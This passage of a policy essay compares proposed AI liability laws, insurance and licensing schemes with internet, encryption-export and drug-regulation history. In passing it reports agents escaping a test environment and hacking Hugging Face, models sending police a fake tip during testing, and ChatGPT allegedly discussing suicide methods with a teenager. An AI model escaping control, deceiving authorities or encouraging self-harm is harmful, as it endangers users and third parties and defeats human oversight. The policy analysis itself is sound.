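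Weil's remark is too strong if it includes negligence. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already support civil cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI built its test environment carelessly. But if Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, its claim could face the economic loss doctrine, as school districts' lawsuits against social media companies did.

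### The chatbot cases so far

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

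Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case under the First Amendment and did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas it expressed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

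Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, even though OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions had reached California courts earlier that month.

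OpenAI has already won a defamation case. In 2023 ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could not show that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed. A company can therefore defeat a weak claim without Section 230, though it may have to pay for two years of litigation first.

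### What the proposals would change

Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the strictest of the current congressional proposals. She released it on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would help people harmed by an agent they never used and whose terms they never agreed to. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

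Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to amend the hacking statute through their AI Agent Accountability Act. Before the bill's release, Hawley described it as a penalty for reckless design and deployment, but the test for developers seems to be lower. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. That is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low bar for a crime. Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

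Ohm would go further in civil cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed giving consumers a right to sue over hacking by AI agents, with strict liability for serious physical injury or death.

Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* covers AI products in general. The two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Congress.wiki. They drew partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, so the bill has roots in a conservative group better known for limiting lawsuits. A claimant could win in four ways:

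- by proving that careless design caused the harm, usually by pointing to a reasonable alternative design
- by proving that the developer failed to warn of a risk it knew about or should have foreseen
- by proving that the product did not match an express promise
- by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in which case it doesn't matter how careful the developer was.

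Under the bill, breaking a safety regulation would automatically make a product defective for the risks the regulation addresses, but obeying it would not guarantee a defence. Developers could not use contracts to escape liability, and states could pass stronger laws. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary.

However, the bill's design and defect claims concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and a company that is still testing a model has neither sold nor distributed it. Victims of agents that escape from a test would therefore struggle to use either claim. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. For small developers, the best reason to worry is the bill's definition of AI, which is wide enough to include a great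 deal of ordinary software.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft bill in March 2026 that combines a duty of care for developers with product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the bill would also end Section 230.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed reducing AI developers' liability in her RISE Act of 2025. A developer would not have to pay for errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its AI to serve a client. Congress.wiki lists exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work. According to PYMNTS, the developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how it performs. The immunity would therefore be a safe harbour that depends on disclosure,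 unlike the immunity in Section 230.

The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive, which now expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability.

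The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Companies can't use it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would help a family like the Raines much more than a company like Hugging Face. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

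| Proposal or law | Who may sue | What they must prove | Main defences and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | People harmed by an AI agent, including third parties | Harm from the agent | Reasonable care is no defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | Reasonable safeguards |
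| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Careless design, poor warning, broken promise or dangerous defect | No duty to warn adults of obvious risks; no strict liability for harm due solely to another party's substantial modification |
| RISE Act | Clients of professionals, in limited cases | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work | Immunity for other errors if the developer publishes the required documents |
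| EU directive | Individuals | Defect, damage and causal link, with some presumptions | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available |

### How long would a new claim take?

Garcia got past a motion to dismiss in seven months, so AI plaintiffs seem to have avoided the long delay that followed *Zeran*. But the later stages of a lawsuit are still slow. K.G.M. waited about three years for her verdict against Meta and YouTube, and New Mexico waited about five for its privacy judgment against Facebook. At that pace, a company that sued this December over the 2026 hacks would get a trial judgment between late 2029 and late 2031, with appeals to follow.

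New legislation would shorten this process less than its sponsors might hope. Judges would have to decide what "reasonable safeguards" means for a hacking agent, and the first developer to lose would appeal. Settlements also slow the development of case law. The Garcia family may have benefited from theirs, but the next family to sue in another state can cite only one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

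For these reasons, relying only on existing law is slower than it sounds. On 9 October, a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The task force did not specify the consequences, according to Eastland. Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". If a developer breaks one of those commitments, a victim would still need to find a legal claim that fits.

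### Why an early shield tends to last

Congress passed Section 230 within nine months of the Prodigy ruling but took 22 years to add a significant exception, for sex trafficking. Bills to repeal Section 230 have failed repeatedly. Some of this is ordinary politics, since the companies the law protected became rich, while the people they would later harm did not yet know they would be harmed.

A liability shield also hides the harm it allows, because cases dismissed at the start produce no internal documents and no rulings on reasonable care. Opponents of the shield then have little evidence to show Congress. Under a liability law, by contrast, companies can point to the expense of each lawsuit. Their lobbying can succeed even before anyone is able to sue, as it did when marketers persuaded Congress to replace California's spam law, which allowed $1,000 claims.

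If Congress is unsure how much liability to impose, it should therefore be warier of granting immunity than of withholding it. The RISE Act's immunity is fairly cautious. It covers developers whose tools are used by professionals who can check an answer before using it, and patients could still sue their doctors. Relying on those checks will become harder to justify as models become better than doctors at some tasks, because a doctor can't easily catch the mistakes of a system that usually knows more. An expiry date would help, since developers would then have to persuade Congress to renew the immunity.

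Legislators can also create a liability shield by accident. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have blocked wrongful-death and product-liability suits, because the Supreme Court has treated such suits as regulation. Supporters of preemption could avoid this by adding a sentence that preserves ordinary injury claims.

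### Who has the documents?

Internal documents did much to make the cases against Meta more expensive, and they will probably do the same in AI cases. The Raines already had their son's conversations, which are the central evidence of what ChatGPT told him. They still need OpenAI's records to show what the company knew and which safeguards it considered. The victim of a hacking agent starts with much less evidence, because the logs that show what the agent did and why are mostly on the developer's computers.

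Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win compensation, since they need only trace the harm to the AI agent. Its supporters seldom mention that it can also limit what the public learns. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, a company can accept liability, dispute only the amount of damages, and object to handing over documents about its safety decisions. The public learned about Instagram's effects on teenagers partly because the states had to prove what Meta knew. A strict liability law would work better with a separate duty to disclose serious incidents, so that others can learn from them.

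### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, or a twentieth of what it imposes on everybody else. In general, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets:

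expected liability = *p* × the smaller of *H* and *A*

The difference affects what the company will spend on safety. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the public $5 billion on average but the company only $250 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. Stricter rules about fault don't help, because the company already expects to lose everything if the disaster happens.

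The problem is smaller for bigger companies. One worth $500 billion would face $5 billion in expected losses, and Google's parent company, which is worth trillions, could in principle face the whole $10 billion. The real figures would be lower, since a company's value would fall sharply after its model caused a disaster. Developers could also afford to pay for many serious accidents. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, including any case in which at least 100 people die. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 100 deaths come to about $1.3 billion. A $50 billion company could pay damages several times higher than that. Liability works for a disaster of that size, but much less well for one that kills a million people.

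The AI LEAD Act would partly address this problem by letting victims sue the deployer, meaning the business or person that used the AI, if the developer is insolvent. Victims would have another source of compensation, but the money would come from hospitals or shops that had little ability to test the model, and the rule would do nothing to make the developer more careful.

**Insurance.** A law could require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would charge more for risky models and could insist on safety measures before any harm occurred. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion per accident. If our $50 billion developer had cover on that scale, the money available for damages would rise from $50 billion to $66 billion. The expected payment would rise from $0.5 billion to $0.66 billion, which is still less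 than 7 per cent of the expected harm.

Full cover is not available. A fair premium for it would be $10 billion, a fifth of the company's value. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held a little over $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Insurers would also have to price a disaster that has never happened. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. Compulsory insurance would still be useful for accidents costing a few billion dollars, because insurers would soon have claims to learn from.

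**Punitive damages** are payments on top of compensation, meant to punish and deter. They are useless after a catastrophe, when the company has nothing left. Weil has proposed awarding them earlier, in cases of smaller harm where the developer's conduct also risked a disaster too large for it to pay for.

Suppose the carelessness that creates the 1 per cent risk also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident. To make up the missing $9.5 billion, a court would have to award $47.5 billion each time the smaller accident happened, because a fifth of $47.5 billion is $9.5 billion. That is 475 times the compensation and almost everything the company owns. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At that limit the award would be $900 million, which adds $180 million to the company's expected costs.

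A legislature could authorise larger penalties, as New Mexico's did for each misleading statement, though Meta is challenging the result as unconstitutional. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur, when each side's experts disagree by a factor of 100 or more. Even so, the idea is worth trying in cases like the 2026 hacks, because a large award for a small accident is one of the few ways damages can change a developer's behaviour before a disaster.

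## What does this history imply for AI licensing proposals?

Damages come too late for a disaster larger than the company that caused it, so some people want a government to be able to stop a dangerous model before its release. Supporters and opponents both tend to call this "licensing", but the word covers five separate steps:

1. Registration: a developer tells an authority that it exists and what it is building.
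2. Disclosure: it publishes or hands over information, such as its safety framework and accident reports.
3. Outside testing: people who do not work for the developer examine its models or its safety measures.
4. A power to block: the developer may go ahead unless an authority or a court orders it to stop.
5. A licence: the developer may not go ahead until an authority says yes.

A power to block models and a licensing requirement differ most when the regulator does nothing. If it is too overworked to review any models, developers can release them all under a blocking power but must keep waiting for approval under licensing.

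### Where the proposals stand

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape. That September the two senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a developer would have to register its models, test them before release and report accidents.

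Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal all later took less strict positions. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill proposed a compulsory federal testing programme instead of a licence.

| Proposal | Outside testing | Power to block | Licence in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Independent audits | Agency could withdraw a licence | Yes |
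| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Testing before release | Oversight body could refuse a licence | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Only for verifiers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Yes, but negotiators disagree about who runs it | Government, with a challenge in federal court | None reported |
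| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Evaluators need no licence | Only if the government persuades a court | No |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Yes, with evaluators inside companies | Government, including over risky training | No, but a waiting period |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the June draft on preempting state AI laws, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how the duties grow with the developer:

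- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release, and must tell a new Commerce Department official about serious incidents.
- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and has more than $50 million in revenue, must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
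- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion, and has more than $5 billion in revenue, must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can then go to court.

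"Catastrophic" here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face hack would not have met that test. But OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident whether or not it harms anyone. That provision would close the gap in California's law.

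Another bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, together with a power to block their release. Cruz praises the light-touch regulation of the 1990s, but in 1997 no American official had that kind of power over a website. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, announced a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework is not yet a bill, and its place on the scale will depend on the text.

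Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Six weeks later, the company's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. He has also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as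 Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### How much of this did the internet have?

The first three steps (registration, disclosure and audits) have plenty of precedents. Since 1998, American hosts that want protection from copyright damages have had to register an agent. Privacy policies and data breach notices are forms of disclosure, and the Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits. But these audits examine services already running, and no social network had to pass a test before it opened.

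Internet regulation offers a partial precedent for blocking. A court shut off much of Napster, and Ofcom can ask a judge to cut off a website. In both cases someone first has to show that the service is breaking the law, whereas the AI proposals would let officials block a system based on a forecast of harm.

Licensing is almost absent from the history of internet regulation. Gambling sites and online banks need licences, but so did casinos and banks before the internet. China has licensed commercial websites since 2000, whereas Europe's E-Commerce Directive forbids member states to require prior authorisation merely because a company offers its service online. The one large American experiment with licensing concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

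### A licence to export software

Until 1996 the United States kept most encryption software on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption they liked at home. Sending it abroad was another matter:

1. The developer asked the State Department whether the program counted as a munition. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the answer.
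2. If it did, the developer had to obtain a licence to export it. No court could review the decision to treat a program as a munition.
3. From 1992, mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits could go abroad after a quick review.
4. Posting a program on the internet could count as an export, because foreigners could download it.

Netscape made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, needed three and a half hours to break a 40-bit test message.

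The rules also produced odd results. Officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book with encryption programs printed in it, but refused to let him export the same programs on a floppy disk.

### Bernstein's challenge

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The government argued that a program is a device that people run. Bernstein replied that programmers also use source code, the form in which they write programs, to explain ideas to one another.

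Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with Daniel Bernstein in 1996 that source code is speech. She then struck down the State Department's licensing rules as applied to his work. In 1997 she did the same to the Commerce Department's rules, after Clinton had moved civilian encryption to that department. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one, holding that the licences were a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication. Courts accept such bans only with tight safeguards, including clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, but the export rules left officials almost free to decide as they liked.

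The victory was less complete than people often remember. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Another appeals court confirmed in April 2000 that source code is speech, but did not decide whether the licences were lawful. EFF, which opposes the recent export controls on AI, is therefore right that it helped to establish the principle that "code is speech". But the appellate ruling that a licensing requirement violated that principle is no longer binding precedent.

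### Why the government gave up

Software companies could identify sales they were losing to foreign competitors, who sold what American companies could not. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. More than 250 of the 435 members of the House co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the export controls. The NSA and the FBI resisted, but much of their evidence was secret, so they could show the public few victims of strong encryption. Online shoppers, however, needed encryption to protect their credit cards.

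The administration announced its retreat in September 1999 and published new rules in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after one technical review. Programmers who made their source code freely available only had to email the government its web address. Officials thus replaced most licences with testing and registration.

The licences kept much of the world on weak encryption for most of the 1990s, which presumably helped the NSA. They also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers into using old export-grade keys, which a large share of secure websites still accepted.

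Liability and audit duties grew over the following years for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous encryption was. A licence delays a sale, so a company can calculate its loss and start lobbying immediately. An audit costs money but lets the product go on sale, and an injured person can sue without the industry's consent. Goldsmith's point that a state can punish anyone with assets on its soil applies well to fines and damages, but an American licence did nothing to stop a programmer in Finland. Courts are also much more willing to let a government punish a false statement, as New Mexico did with Facebook's, than to let it require approval of statements in advance.

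Vermeer advises caution about copying the encryption model for AI. Export licences for finished models would have the same weakness, since a copy may already have left the country and Chinese companies build capable models too. A licence for large training runs would be easier to enforce, because officials can inspect the data centres.

### The same rules in 2026

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, July 2024) lists the export regulations among the laws that might support some AI oversight without a new statute. Two years later, the Trump administration tried to use them for that purpose.

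According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order expressly created no licence, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have done so without a statute. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

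Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. It also had to treat a chatbot's answer as a "release" of the model's technology, although the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department's best reply is that a competitor who collects enough answers can train its own model on them. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner that program as a release.

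The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company waited 12 days for approval of a wider release.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The Democratic-leaning think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to the administration's feud with Anthropic over military contracts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime. Two episodes hardly amount to a regime, and the first was a block after release.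 Still, OpenAI did wait for permission, and the government had not published its framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), which leaves companies to ask officials what they want.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit is useful, but a future administration could cite military intelligence, as the June letter did, and argue that the limit does not apply.

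### What produced licensing for medicines

The history of American drug regulation shows what it can take for a government to require advance approval. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the stock only because the product was called an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

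Congress had been considering versions of a bill to strengthen drug law since 1933, and Roosevelt signed the final one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became public. The law did not require a full licence. A company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could normally start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. Congress did not require positive approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence under the 1938 law.

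So drug licensing took two disasters, each with identifiable victims and a single obvious cause. It also needed a bill that was ready to pass, an agency with inspectors, and a product that scientists could test on animals before sale. Frontier AI now has the bills and a small number of companies to inspect, but it has had no comparable disaster, and its tests are much less settled. Licensing could also have serious drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had more than halved since 1962, though other causes probably contributed.

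Amodei's 60 to 90 days and the 30 days in Trump's order look more like the 1938 law than the 1962 one.

### Would it protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The encryption licences give Sacks's objection some support. Netscape could afford lawyers and two versions of its browser, while Bernstein could not publish his own program.

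Spending thresholds partly answer the objection that licensing protects established companies. Altman wanted to spare small companies in 2023, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. But a threshold starts to apply to a new competitor just as it becomes a serious one. If approval takes six months, the established company can sell its approved model while the competitor waits. The objection is therefore weak against registration, disclosure and audits, but much stronger against a licence with no deadline for approval.

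### Would it restrain speech?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that when a company needs officials' approval to earn revenue, those officials can demand concessions, including over what a model may say. It points to China's veto over AI products. The worry is realistic because an administration that disliked a chatbot's politics could delay its release without giving that reason.

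Bernstein's case does not settle the matter for AI, because he wanted other mathematicians to read his code, and nobody reads billions of model weights to learn an idea. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, so a licence that depended on them would be the hardest to defend in court. An order about bioweapons or escaped agents would be easier to defend, especially with the safeguards that the export rules lacked. The FRONTIER Act has most of them, including a written finding, an expiry date and a hearing at which the government must justify itself. Anthropic's leaked bill would protect speech better by requiring the government to go to court first, but a judge might take days to understand an emergency that had developed in hours.

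### Would the regulator know enough?

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing expert verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. This avoids the mistake of the 40-bit limit, which officials kept while faster computers made 40-bit encryption nearly worthless. However, the bill repeats part of that mistake by letting the new Commerce official raise its computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. A dangerous model that cost less to train than today's could therefore escape all of the bill's requirements.

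Letting developers choose their own verifiers is also a weakness. Websites chose TRUSTe, and it skipped reviews that it had promised. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a fix. This gives verifiers a better incentive than TRUSTe had. But the verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either. A verifier could keep recommending fixes to protect itself, or approve a model because no one could prove the approval wrong.

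Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, which would at least give the government some knowledge of its own. The regulator knows little, which is a good reason to begin with a fixed waiting period and a power to block. To block a model, officials would have to find a specific danger and defend that finding, which is hard, but they would not have to certify that a model was safe.
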